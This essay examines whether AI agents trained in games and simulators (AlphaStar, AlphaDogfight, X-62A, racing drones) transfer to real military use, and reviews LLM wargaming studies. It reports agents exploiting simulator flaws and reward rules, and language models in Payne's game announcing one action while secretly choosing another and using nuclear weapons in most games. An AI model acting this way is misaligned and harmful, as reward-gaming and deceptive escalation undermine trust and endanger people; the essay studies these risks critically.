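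Despite their similarities, StarCraft and war differ in what an agent knows about the rules. StarCraft's code specifies exactly how much damage each weapon does, and nobody has such code for war. Goecks and colleagues describe a RAND study by Walsh and others that compared ten games with ten military command tasks. It found that the real tasks were very different from the games, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit.

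The researchers also tested AlphaStar in the environment it had trained in. The game's publisher changed the maps in use a few weeks before the ladder matches, and rather than retrain AlphaStar, the researchers had it play only on the four maps that remained from its training. This was reasonable for an experiment, and human players also pick their maps, but a warship may have to fight in unfamiliar waters.

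Scoring also differs. The rules of StarCraft determine who wins, but the ship agent's score depends on the penalties its designers chose. Two navies could train agents on the same simulator with different penalties and end up with weapons that behave differently, even though each scores very well under its own penalties.

A developer can measure a game program's win rate over thousands of matches, but a navy can't do that in real combat. The enemy may benefit more from repeated play, because if every ship in a fleet carries the same frozen policy, an encounter with any of them is another game against the same opponent. This is closer to the attack on KataGo than to AlphaStar's anonymous matches.

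The greatest difference is that StarCraft has no civilians. AlphaStar is told whether the owner of each visible unit is "agent, opponent, or neutral". It never has to work out whether something is an enemy, which is the whole problem with the approaching aircraft. If it fires at the wrong moment, it loses only time and position. A larger version of StarCraft would still not contain the decision that matters most to the ship agent.

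Proponents could add civilians, false identities and uncertain rules to a simulator and train an agent in it with AlphaStar's league training, which may well be worth doing. But somebody would have to estimate how often airliners stray off course and attackers disguise their identity, and AlphaStar's success can't show whether those estimates are right. Proponents can reasonably claim that the learning methods carry over to other problems, but a result in StarCraft is weak evidence that a weapon will identify its targets correctly.

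### Game methods in military simulators

Several teams have tried these methods on scenarios closer to war. For their StarCraft II version of the brigade attack, Goecks and colleagues edited the map and used the game's science-fiction units as approximate equivalents of military ones. A flying gunship called a Banshee, for example, represented Army aviation. The agent gained 10 points for each enemy unit it destroyed and for crossing a dry riverbed, and lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed and for retreating. After 8,000 simulated battles, it scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units.

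In the comparison, the person played only ten battles, against the same built-in bot that the agent had trained on. Goecks and colleagues also had to estimate how much damage each unit could do and withstand, and they chose values to keep the fight challenging for both sides. Balancing the sides makes sense in a game, but real forces are often badly mismatched.

*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports a test in Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat game on a board of hexagons. With two to four units a side on a ten-by-ten board, the learned agent averaged 1,096 points, compared with 814 for a scripted one. But the learned agent had trained and played from only one starting position. When the starting positions varied, an agent that observed the whole board learned very slowly. Agents that saw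 their immediate surroundings in detail and the rest only roughly learned faster, but whether they could beat the scripted agent had not yet been tested.

Earlier projects at the school had failed on larger boards. Black and Darken hoped to handle these boards by copying a chain of command, in which a commander program sets goals for managers, which direct individual units. Black's 2024 dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, reports that initial tests of this hierarchy "did not show improved performance". He had more success combining methods. In one combination, a learned program made the high-level decisions and scripts carried them out. In another, a program predicted at each step which of several learned or scripted policies would do best and gave it control. The second approach scored 62.6 per cent higher than the best single policy. Black and Darken wrote that no AI agent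 had yet been shown to outperform people in wargaming generally.

Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator used by armed forces in several countries, is much more detailed. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues trained a program to defend a stretch of coast in this simulator with a frigate, artillery and six fighter aircraft. The program won 85 per cent of 500 test games. The attacker sent two groups of tanks and a frigate along the same routes in every game, whereas a person would have tried another route after a few losses. The win rate therefore shows that the program had learned to defeat one fixed plan.

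Their scoring shows how much judgement goes into a reward. The program earned 0.5 points for moving a unit and 5 for attacking. A win earned it 100 points, plus one for each of the 10,800 steps that remained. A unit that kept moving through all 10,800 steps would collect 5,400 points, about half of what the fastest possible win would add. The researchers also gave the program a curiosity reward for reaching situations it had failed to predict. Combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

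Chance and colleagues tested a trained program in RET, a simpler simulator that leaves out fuel, fatigue and morale. The program won 91 per cent of its campaigns against a superior force, while a plan written by a person won 27 per cent. The program had practised for 17,587 campaigns and the human plan was fixed in advance, so the result does not compare the program with a commander who could react.

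Del Rio, Szehr and Antonucci also trained agents in Command: Modern Operations. They conclude that the successes of reinforcement learning in games carry over only partly to practical wargaming. They blame shortages of money and data, and software that rarely meets the technical requirements. Realistic simulators also respond so slowly that training can take impractically long. Chance and colleagues' program managed about 85 steps a second in the detailed simulator and 735 in the simple one, while each of AlphaStar's learning agents processed about 50,000 a second, counting repeats. The steps are not equivalent, but at 85 a second, a program would need more than a year and a half to process as many as one AlphaStar agent did in a day. A developer who wants a league of hundreds of opponents will be tempted to use the simpler simulator, which gives agents more to exploit.

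The flaws that agents find can be of some use. Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control*, say that their agent unexpectedly helped improve a wargame engine by discovering and exploiting weaknesses in its design. They suggest using reinforcement learning to test other defence systems during development, which is consistent with the case for limited use.

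The agents may also be useful for showing planners attacks they would rather not face. In RET, the program held its aircraft at the edge of the defenders' missile range until all the aircraft assigned to suppress air defences could attack together. Chance and colleagues warn that a real commander might find the risks unacceptable, but they think the other side should prepare for such an attack anyway. A planner can consider that advice and reject it. But if the same program served as the ship agent's training opponent, the agent would learn to fight an enemy undeterred by losses and might respond badly to a cautious one.

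## How far flying and driving skills transfer to real machines

None of the game-playing agents had to control a real machine. A StarCraft unit responds to an order almost at once, but a real aircraft has weight, its engine takes time to respond, and its sensor readings contain errors. Engineers can measure these effects, so physics and sensing should be the easiest parts of the fidelity gap to close. The United States has been testing learned policies in a real fighter jet since December 2022.

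### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began with a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Eight teams built agents to fly an F-16 in a close-range gun fight against one other aircraft. Pope, Ide and colleagues entered the three-day final for Lockheed Martin and describe it in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023). The agents first fought programs written by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and then one another. The best four went on to a knockout tournament and could also fight a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course for F-16 pilots.

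Heron Systems, a small company, won the tournament, and its agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0. Lockheed's agent came second and also won all five of its fights against a human expert.

An agent damaged its opponent without firing anything, whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, so a second at 500 feet did five times as much damage as a second at 2,500. Agents could adjust their controls 50 times a second, which suits a task that depends on holding the nose very steady.

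The simulator also gave each agent the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise. A real fighter has to estimate most of this from radar, infrared or the pilot's eyes, and it has no instrument that measures the enemy's health. Small errors matter because at 3,000 feet the cone reaches only about 52 feet to either side of its centre line. A target crossing at 500 feet a second moves 50 feet by the time a sensor reading is a tenth of a second old.

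Pope and colleagues say that their agent took aggressive head-on shots. US training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft might collide, so human pilots rarely practise them, whereas a collision in a simulator only lowers the agent's score. The 5–0 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce very precise flying, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would perform in a fight where both sides have imperfect information and want to survive. Pope and colleagues listed imperfect information among the things to add before moving to real aircraft.

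### Into the X-62A

DARPA's next test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. Machine-learning agents first controlled it in December 2022. Ryan Hefron, the Air Force officer who managed the programme, said afterwards that there had been no major problems but that the results differed in some ways from the simulations.

Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DARPA's figure doesn't separate changes to the learned policies from changes to the software around them. Either way, the system that eventually fought had been corrected repeatedly during flight testing as well as trained in a simulator.

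In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, and DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that in May 2024 the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet.

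DARPA (2026) says these flights "proved an AI agent could autonomously pilot a fighter jet in a dogfight". That is a fair description of the flying, but without the results of the fights, outsiders can't tell how much of their simulator advantage the agents kept in real flight.

### Live sensors and ordinary aircraft

Test flights can leave out much of the sensing problem. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that aircraft like the X-62A typically fly with simulated sensor readings, and the target may exist only as a data file. This lets engineers test one thing at a time, but they may learn little from a successful flight about how the policy copes with a noisy sensor.

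In April 2026 the Air Force Test Pilot School gave the agent a real sensor, a pod that finds other aircraft by their heat. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the X-62A intercepted a live T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Lockheed, which built the pod and the agent, doesn't say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The result is encouraging evidence that the agent can use the sensor data, which is mainly what the intercepts tested if the T-38 flew predictably.

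The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so a policy that works in it might still fail in another. In July DARPA and the Air Force began testing an agent, with a human on the loop to supervise it, in one of a group of ordinary F-16s converted under the VENOM programme (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). The tests should eventually show how much a policy's performance varies between aircraft of the same type.

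The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. On the last of three flights, it faced a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred for a long-range missile attack and told the pilot on board when to fire. As with the American intercepts, the public account comes from companies with a commercial interest in the product, and it doesn't include a win rate.

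### Varying the simulator and correcting it

Researchers have measured the transfer of skills from simulation far better with small racing drones, because they can afford to crash them and are free to publish the results. They deal with errors in a simulator's physics in two ways.

One is domain randomisation, which means changing physical values such as weight, drag and motor strength from one training run to the next. Let ξ (xi) stand for one set of these values. Ordinary training maximises J(π, ξ₀), the policy's score under the engineers' best estimate. Domain randomisation instead maximises

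E( J(π, ξ) )

which is the average score over a whole range of values.

Suppose engineers estimate that a drone can brake at 30 metres per second squared, but the true figure could be a tenth higher or lower. At 20 metres per second, the drone would need 6.7 metres to stop if the estimate is right and 7.4 metres if the motors are a tenth weaker. A policy trained only on the estimate might start braking 7 metres from an obstacle and, with the weaker motors, hit it. A policy trained across the range of possible braking strengths would learn to brake earlier, which wastes a little time when the motors are as strong as expected.

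Ferede and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured the trade-off between robustness and speed on real drones in *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025). Policies trained in simulation without randomisation failed on a real drone. More randomisation made the policies more robust but slower. A single policy trained across a very wide range could fly two quite different drones, with three-inch and five-inch propellers, though not quite as fast as policies made for each.

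The other approach is to correct the simulator with flight data. Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel did this for Swift, a racing drone they described in *Nature* in 2023. They first trained its policy for 100 million steps in a simulator, which took under an hour on a desktop computer. Then they flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while cameras around the room recorded its exact path.

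The researchers used the recordings to calculate the simulator's error at each moment. For example, if the simulator predicted an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared and the drone reached only 27, the error was −3. They fitted a model to these errors and added its predictions to the simulator. They did the same for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, then trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

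The autonomous drone Swift raced three human champions around a course of seven gates and won 15 of the 25 races. It set the fastest time, about half a second faster than the best human time. The course was indoors, Swift had trained on that exact layout, and the pilots had only a week to practise on it. Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, though human pilots can often keep flying after one.

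A later drone from Delft worked in less controlled conditions. *MonoRace*, a 2026 paper, describes the drone, which used a single camera and no external tracking system. Its engineers calibrated the camera from the drone's own flight data. In April 2025 the drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi, beating the other autonomous drones and then three human champions in knockout races. It reached about 100 kilometres an hour.

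These are the strongest results for sim-to-real transfer in this field. They depend on flying the machine, comparing its motion with the simulator's and training again. This takes very little time with a small drone, but the X-62A's first 21 flights with learned agents took nine months. Collecting data on what happens when a missile hits a crewed aircraft would be even harder.

### One policy in several simulated aircraft

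A military policy may also have to fly a different aircraft from the one it trained in. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) tested this with simulated fighters in long-range missile duels. The policy chooses changes in heading, height and speed and decides when to fire. A conventional flight controller then turns those changes into throttle and control-surface movements.

One policy trained on the F-16 alone and another on five types of aircraft. With no further training, each policy then flew 960 duels in each type, always against a fixed scripted opponent. In one version of the test, the flight controller used settings for the aircraft it was flying, and in the other it kept its F-16 settings. The table gives the percentage of duels won, and its last column shows how a scripted pilot did in the same aircraft.

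| Simulated aircraft | F-16 policy, matching controller | F-16 policy, F-16 controller | Five-aircraft policy, matching controller | Scripted pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 | 8.8 |

The F-16 policy's win rate fell from 52.8 per cent in the F-16 to 22.0 per cent in the F/A-18. The scripted pilot's win rate fell by an even larger proportion, so much of the policy's drop may come from the simulated F/A-18 being harder to win with rather than from a failure to transfer. The policy also did much better in the F-22 than in the F-16, the aircraft it had trained on. A raw win rate is therefore a poor measure of how much skill has transferred.

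The controller made a much clearer difference. With F-16 settings, the same policy won 1.9 per cent of its duels in the F/A-18 and none in the F-22, because these aircraft couldn't carry out even good tactical choices. Training on all five aircraft types raised the average win rate from 47 to 55 per cent and improved results even in the F-16, which supports the proponents' belief in varied practice. But with the wrong controller settings, the policy trained on all five types also won fewer than 1 per cent of its duels in the F/A-18 and F-22.

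All of this transfer is from one simulation to another. The five aircraft share the same flight-modelling software, and Sun and Tan say that the simulator simplifies radar and missiles and only partly models weather, terrain and electronic warfare. From an old experiment, they could recover only the overall percentages, not the results of individual duels, so readers can't check how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

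### A filter between the policy and the aircraft

Engineers can also limit the damage from a policy that transfers badly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes a program called Guardrails that sits between the pilot, human or artificial, and the aircraft's controls. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a fixed recovery manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It then finds the point on that path where the aircraft would come closest to breaking a limit.

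Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet, and the aircraft is in a dive from which the recovery would bottom out at 5,400. The margin is 400 feet. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes more of the recovery manoeuvre into the pilot's command:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command

Here λ (lambda) is 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises to 1 at those limits. When λ is 0.25, a pilot command of 1 g and a recovery command of 5 g combine so that the aircraft pulls 2 g. The pilot keeps partial control until the danger is close, whereas many older systems take over completely.

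The researchers tested the Guardrails filter in 14 scenarios over five X-62A flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and flight area, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time. These flights didn't use a learned policy, so they tested only the filter. Fourteen successes are also compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five.

Guardrails needs a model of the aircraft to predict the recovery, so damage that changes how the aircraft flies could make its predictions wrong. It also works only for limits that engineers can express using quantities the system can measure, such as a minimum altitude. A rule against firing on civilian aircraft is hard to express this way because the ship agent can't measure whether an aircraft is civilian.

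### Heat, wind and hills at Fort Irwin

Engineers usually choose the conditions for flight tests. The US Army had less control in July 2026, when it took nearly 100 new technologies to Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert for a mock battle against an American regiment that specialises in playing the enemy. The battle ran from 20 to 29 July (U.S. Army, *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026).

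The desert caused many of the problems. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reported from the site that some drones overheated, strong winds limited how far they could fly, and ridges cut their connection to the operator. Dust stuck to camera lenses. The mock enemy's jammers disrupted the drones' video until soldiers flew them higher. 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's report on the exercise, adds that servers overheated, batteries ran flat and would not charge, and soldiers cooled failing antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

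Soldiers, not learned policies, flew the drones and chose the targets in this exercise. By the Journal's account they had no help from AI, although DefenseScoop mentions that some drones could track a target automatically. The exercise still helps show what a simulator might leave out. One sergeant found that his Anduril drone overheated if it stayed in the air too long while searching for targets. In a simulator that doesn't model heat, staying up that long would carry no penalty, so a policy could easily learn to do it. Anduril says it had already tested the drone in hot and cold conditions.

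Correcting a simulator also depends on knowing why something went wrong. The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would manage alone, and the companies later disputed some of the soldiers' accounts. Teledyne, which makes one of the drones, questioned a reported delay and said that operators had received very little training. The maker of a drone that took ten minutes to launch said that the drones in the exercise were more than three years old and that their batteries might have degraded. Without good records, engineers might change the simulator to account for a drone fault when the problem was really an operator's mistake.

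There is less evidence on driving. In 2022, also at Fort Irwin, three teams in DARPA's RACER programme sent uncrewed vehicles across rough ground on more than 40 runs of about two miles each, at speeds just under 20 miles an hour. DARPA said the main difficulty was identifying and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds. Ground vehicles have to detect hazards such as rocks hidden by bushes, while aircraft usually fly through empty air. The teams could develop their software on real terrain as well as in simulation, so the runs don't show how much simulated practice contributed.

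### Flying well against the wrong enemy

Engineers could correct Swift's simulator with 50 seconds of flight data because air resistance behaves the same way after it is measured. An enemy may well change its behaviour by studying the drone and looking for ways to make it crash. Data on the enemy's earlier behaviour would then be of little use for correcting a simulator.

Swift won most of its races while ignoring its opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it always flew for the fastest expected time, so it could take too many risks when ahead and too few when behind. It could still win because a racing drone has few ways to slow its rival. In a dogfight, almost everything a pilot does is meant to spoil the opponent's plans. The human pilot in the AlphaDogfight final changed his tactics for the fifth fight and lasted longer, but still lost.

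Engineers could also apply domain randomisation to the enemy by varying how it attacks, which would probably make the policy more robust. But they would have to guess the range of a foreign navy's deceptions, whereas they can measure a drone's motors and set a sensible range around the result. A policy that performs well on average over that range can also be highly exploitable, which matters more against an enemy than against the weather because an enemy can deliberately target the policy's weaknesses.

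Because flying skills learned in simulation transfer reliably to real aircraft, researchers can study this problem in the air. The Air Force could have skilled pilots fight the same frozen policy many times, tell them to look for weaknesses, and publish how their results changed. The pilots would still be Americans imagining a foreign enemy, but they could learn from each fight, as a real enemy would.

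## Do simulated opponents behave like real ones?

An American pilot who plays a foreign pilot in a test flight relies on intelligence reports, his own training and a lot of guesswork. A scripted opponent follows its author's idea of how the enemy fights, a learned one is trained on recordings or by practicing against itself, and a language model draws on what people have written about war. An agent that trains against any of these opponents will also adapt to the mistakes in the opponent's sources.

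### Scripts, hawks and doves

Scripted enemies are still common. In *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments*, Ganger and Leal (2022) complained that the physics in military simulators had become very realistic, but the enemies still followed scripts or fixed rules. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 25 specialists and found that most training environments for autonomous cyber defence also use attackers with a fixed strategy.

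A script has the advantage that an intelligence officer can read it, compare it with the enemy's doctrine and correct it. But for the ship agent, a script might make the attacker follow a civil air route until it is 40 kilometres from the ship and then dive. The agent will learn that an aircraft beyond 40 kilometres is harmless, and the attacker will keep diving at the same point however many aircraft it loses.

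The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* describes a simulation at Beihang University in which engineers based the drones' rules on animal behaviour. Defending drones picked out the most vulnerable attacker, as hawks do, while the attackers dodged like doves. In a battle of five against five, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers modelled the drones' flight more realistically than most animal-inspired studies do, but Justin Bradley, an American specialist in autonomous aircraft, considered the work a relatively minor advance. He told the Journal that real drones can't yet sense well enough to know where the others are.

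The doves are also a doubtful model of an enemy because their way of escaping evolved over a very long time and won't change after a single defeat, while the people who operate a drone swarm can change its software overnight. The 5.3 seconds therefore measures only how well one set of rules beats another.

### Recordings and self-play

Imitation learning can reproduce habits, hesitations and blunders that scriptwriters would not think to include. But records of real combat are scarce, so a policy meant to imitate the enemy usually learns from friendly officers playing that role.

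In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at China's National Defence University had built a "virtual commander" to stand in for a senior officer in large computer wargames. They designed it to think like an experienced commander, flaws included, and limited its memory to imitate forgetting. This is a serious attempt at realism, but it imitates a Chinese officer. China's armed forces have not fought a war since the late 1970s, so even their knowledge of their own commanders must come mostly from exercises.

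*Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning* (Ballard, 2022) describes a more flexible form of imitation called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers players' goals from recordings of their play, then trains a policy to pursue those goals. Such an opponent could respond sensibly to situations outside the recordings. It could also go badly wrong, because different goals may explain the same moves. An attacker who turns back from a ship might be short of fuel, afraid of the ship or testing its reactions.

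Self-play needs no recordings because the agents learn their behaviour from the game's rules and reward. Ganger and Leal tried it on a small grid. Each side had to pass more intelligence to a receiver than its opponent did, while jamming the opponent's radio channels. Three agents each trained for 500 rounds of 100 games. In the final comparison, they won all 60 of their games against a scripted opponent, which delivered only the two points of intelligence its aircraft started with. The agents had learned to use the aircraft as a relay for five more points from a command post. In a simpler version, they learned to set a transmitter and a receiver to different channels, wait for the enemy to jam one, and then switch to the other.

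Ganger and Leal call these clever tricks human-level behaviour, but they acknowledge that the script was weak and that beating it does not make a strategy strong. The agents could also see the whole board. Ballard observes that very strong learned agents often do things no rational human would choose, so strength does not make an agent humanlike. For the ship agent, self-play could show what a capable attacker might do under the simulator's rules, but it provides no information about what a particular navy believes, what its captains fear or what their government has forbidden.

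### People who play the enemy

A human red team, the people who play the enemy, can invent a plan mid-game and notice when the other side is complacent. People are also slow, expensive and inconsistent. A team of wargamers wrote this year in War on the Rocks, an American online defence journal, that players also bring biases from their own careers and that games push them to act where real leaders might wait.

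The best-known case of a red team surprising its organisers is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise that cost about $250 million and mixed live forces with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team. The US side expected to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. When it issued an ultimatum, he attacked first with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats, sinking 16 US warships in the simulation.

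The organisers restored the ships and continued. They later ordered Van Riper's side to switch on its air-defence radars, which made them easy to destroy, and he gave up his command in protest. The organisers had a reasonable motive, because thousands of troops still had live exercises to complete. But the official report acknowledged that the restrictions eventually made the outcome scripted.

A computer simulation determined that the ships had sunk, so the episode does not prove that the attack would have worked at sea. It is better evidence that the organisers had not planned for an enemy commander who would refuse to use his radios and would attack first. A human red team helps only to the extent that the organisers let it win. An agent trained on the later part of the exercise would have learned to fight an opponent who leaves his radars on.

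### Realistic, strong or varied

Trainers want a simulated adversary to be realistic, strong and varied, but these aims conflict. A realistic simulation of a badly trained navy would fire too early and get lost, and the ship agent might come to depend on those errors. A very strong attacker would coordinate its missiles perfectly, and an agent trained against it could become too quick to fire at anything uncertain. Varied attackers prepare the agent for surprises, but some will behave in ways no enemy would, and the agent has to spend training time on those too.

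An agent trained against an unrealistic opponent can lose to the real one, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the simulated enemy is the player from the earlier example, who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, an agent that always plays paper gains 0.25 a round against this player. Always playing rock scores 0 and always playing scissors scores −0.25, so training will teach the agent to always play paper. If the real enemy plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each, always playing paper loses 0.25 a round. An enemy who notices the pattern will play scissors every time, and the agent will lose 1 a round.

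The table compares this agent with a more cautious one and with one that picks each move a third of the time.

| Agent's policy | Enemy favours rock, as in training | Enemy favours scissors | Enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Paper half the time, the others a quarter each | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the enemy will keep favouring rock, and assume that otherwise it adapts. Always playing paper then has an expected score of 0.25q − (1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 80 per cent. A trainer who is only 70 per cent sure that the enemy will keep favouring rock would do better to choose the policy with an expected score of zero.

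A stronger training opponent would not solve the problem by itself. In rock-paper-scissors, the hardest opponent to beat picks each move at random a third of the time, and every policy scores 0 on average against it. Training against this opponent would not favor any policy, so the agent might end up always playing rock, which an adaptive enemy could beat every time by playing paper.

Training against varied opponents has a similar weakness if it rewards only the average score. If an agent meets three enemies equally often, each favouring a different move, every fixed policy averages 0 over the three. An agent that can watch its opponent for a while, work out which one it faces and respond could earn 0.25 a round in a long match. A warship that has 36 seconds to deal with its first attack has far less opportunity to learn who is attacking.

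### A red team whose opponent changed

Ballard tested something close to this at the US Naval Postgraduate School, using a board of hexagons with two or five units per team. He first trained a blue team to beat a stationary enemy, then froze its policy and trained a red team to defeat it. Finally, he made the blue units move at random either a quarter or three-quarters of the time and had the two teams fight 100 battles. He repeated the procedure 304 times with different learning algorithms and settings.

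The red teams won an average of 32 per cent of the final battles, where winning meant destroying every blue unit. In 180 of the 304 runs they won none. Training a red team five times as long made no significant difference to its results overall, as one would expect from the rock-paper-scissors example.

But the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ballard doesn't report how often the red teams won before blue changed, and some may never have been much good. Whether blue moved at random a quarter or three-quarters of the time also made no significant difference across all the runs, although it did with one of the three algorithms. If the change in blue's behaviour had caused most of the failures, the bigger change should have caused more of them. The number of blue units mattered far more. Random movement is also a poor imitation of an enemy who changes plan for a reason. A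 better test would record red's win rate before and after the change, and let blue learn from its defeats.

### Language models compared with experts

Language models can play the enemy in a discussion, explain their decisions and play hundreds of games in a day. In principle, they can also take on any personality a designer describes. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the models' decisions matched those of people. The models they used are now several generations old, but few other studies have had as many expert players.

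The game was a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Teams advised the US president on how to respond to a crowd of Chinese militia boats around an American carrier group, then on what to do after a new AI weapon misfired and killed some of the crews. Teams had 21 possible actions over the two rounds. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulate the discussions of 80 teams in the main version of the test.

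GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action, so a model could match the experts merely because its choices were erratic. In some cases the models were more restrained than the experts. All three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically.

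Lamparth and colleagues also told the models to play teams of pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", but their choices did not change significantly. The simulated players also rarely argued. This is a serious fault in an adversary that is supposed to be varied, because a designer might believe that a hundred personalities had tested the ship agent when it had in effect faced the same opponent each time. Newer models may play such roles better, but someone would have to check that their decisions change along with their manner of speaking.

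The experts were also playing advisers on the American side, so a model that matched them on every action could still be a poor imitation of the Chinese officers on the other side.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in some form, often in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison, so it could not show whether the models escalated more than people would have.

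### Nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied the same question with more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline.

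At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The other side backed down after nuclear threats and attacks only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents made its attack more extreme than it had chosen.

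GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack shortly before time ran out. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the scenario.

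A developer who tested GPT-5.2 as a training opponent only in open-ended scenarios would have concluded that it was timid, and an agent trained against it in those scenarios would have learned that it could safely exploit an opponent's restraint.

### Is the cause the training data or the game?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, quoted in War on the Rocks, blame the texts that language models learn from, which they call "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". Strategists have written much more about threats and nuclear bargaining than about crises that ended quietly. Payne likewise suggests that Cold War writing, some of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, may have influenced the models. He thinks later training, in which people reward a model for helpful and harmless answers, may explain why GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced certain defeat, though he cannot confirm this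 from outside the company.

The wargamers writing in War on the Rocks suspect the games instead. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. Over several turns the countries avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. The team then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players set their own aims in these two versions. In the third, the team gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed.

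They ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in that the players had no assigned goals and could describe any move instead of picking from a list.

Payne's rules favour the second explanation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead wins the game. A player who always stays one step below the opponent will therefore lose ground every turn. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces, but the rules still reward escalation. Using a nuclear weapon may simply be good play under these rules, and a strong opponent in this game will differ from a realistic national leader.

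The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, however, because all three played under the same rules and behaved differently. GPT-5.2 accepted defeat in open-ended games where Claude made nuclear threats. The wargamers' third version doesn't rule out the training data as a cause either. Red could have pursued its goals through trade or negotiation, and its preference for force may well have come from that data. An instruction to win and a habit of thinking about winning in military terms could each be harmless alone.

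An experiment could separate them by using one crisis and independently varying whether the players receive an objective and whether they choose moves from a list or write their own. Testing five models on each of the four versions, with 30 games per combination, would take 600 games, which language models could play quickly. Human teams would have to play the same four versions, since people may also escalate when a game rewards it. Without human results, nobody can tell whether 95 per cent is high for this game or about what officers would produce.

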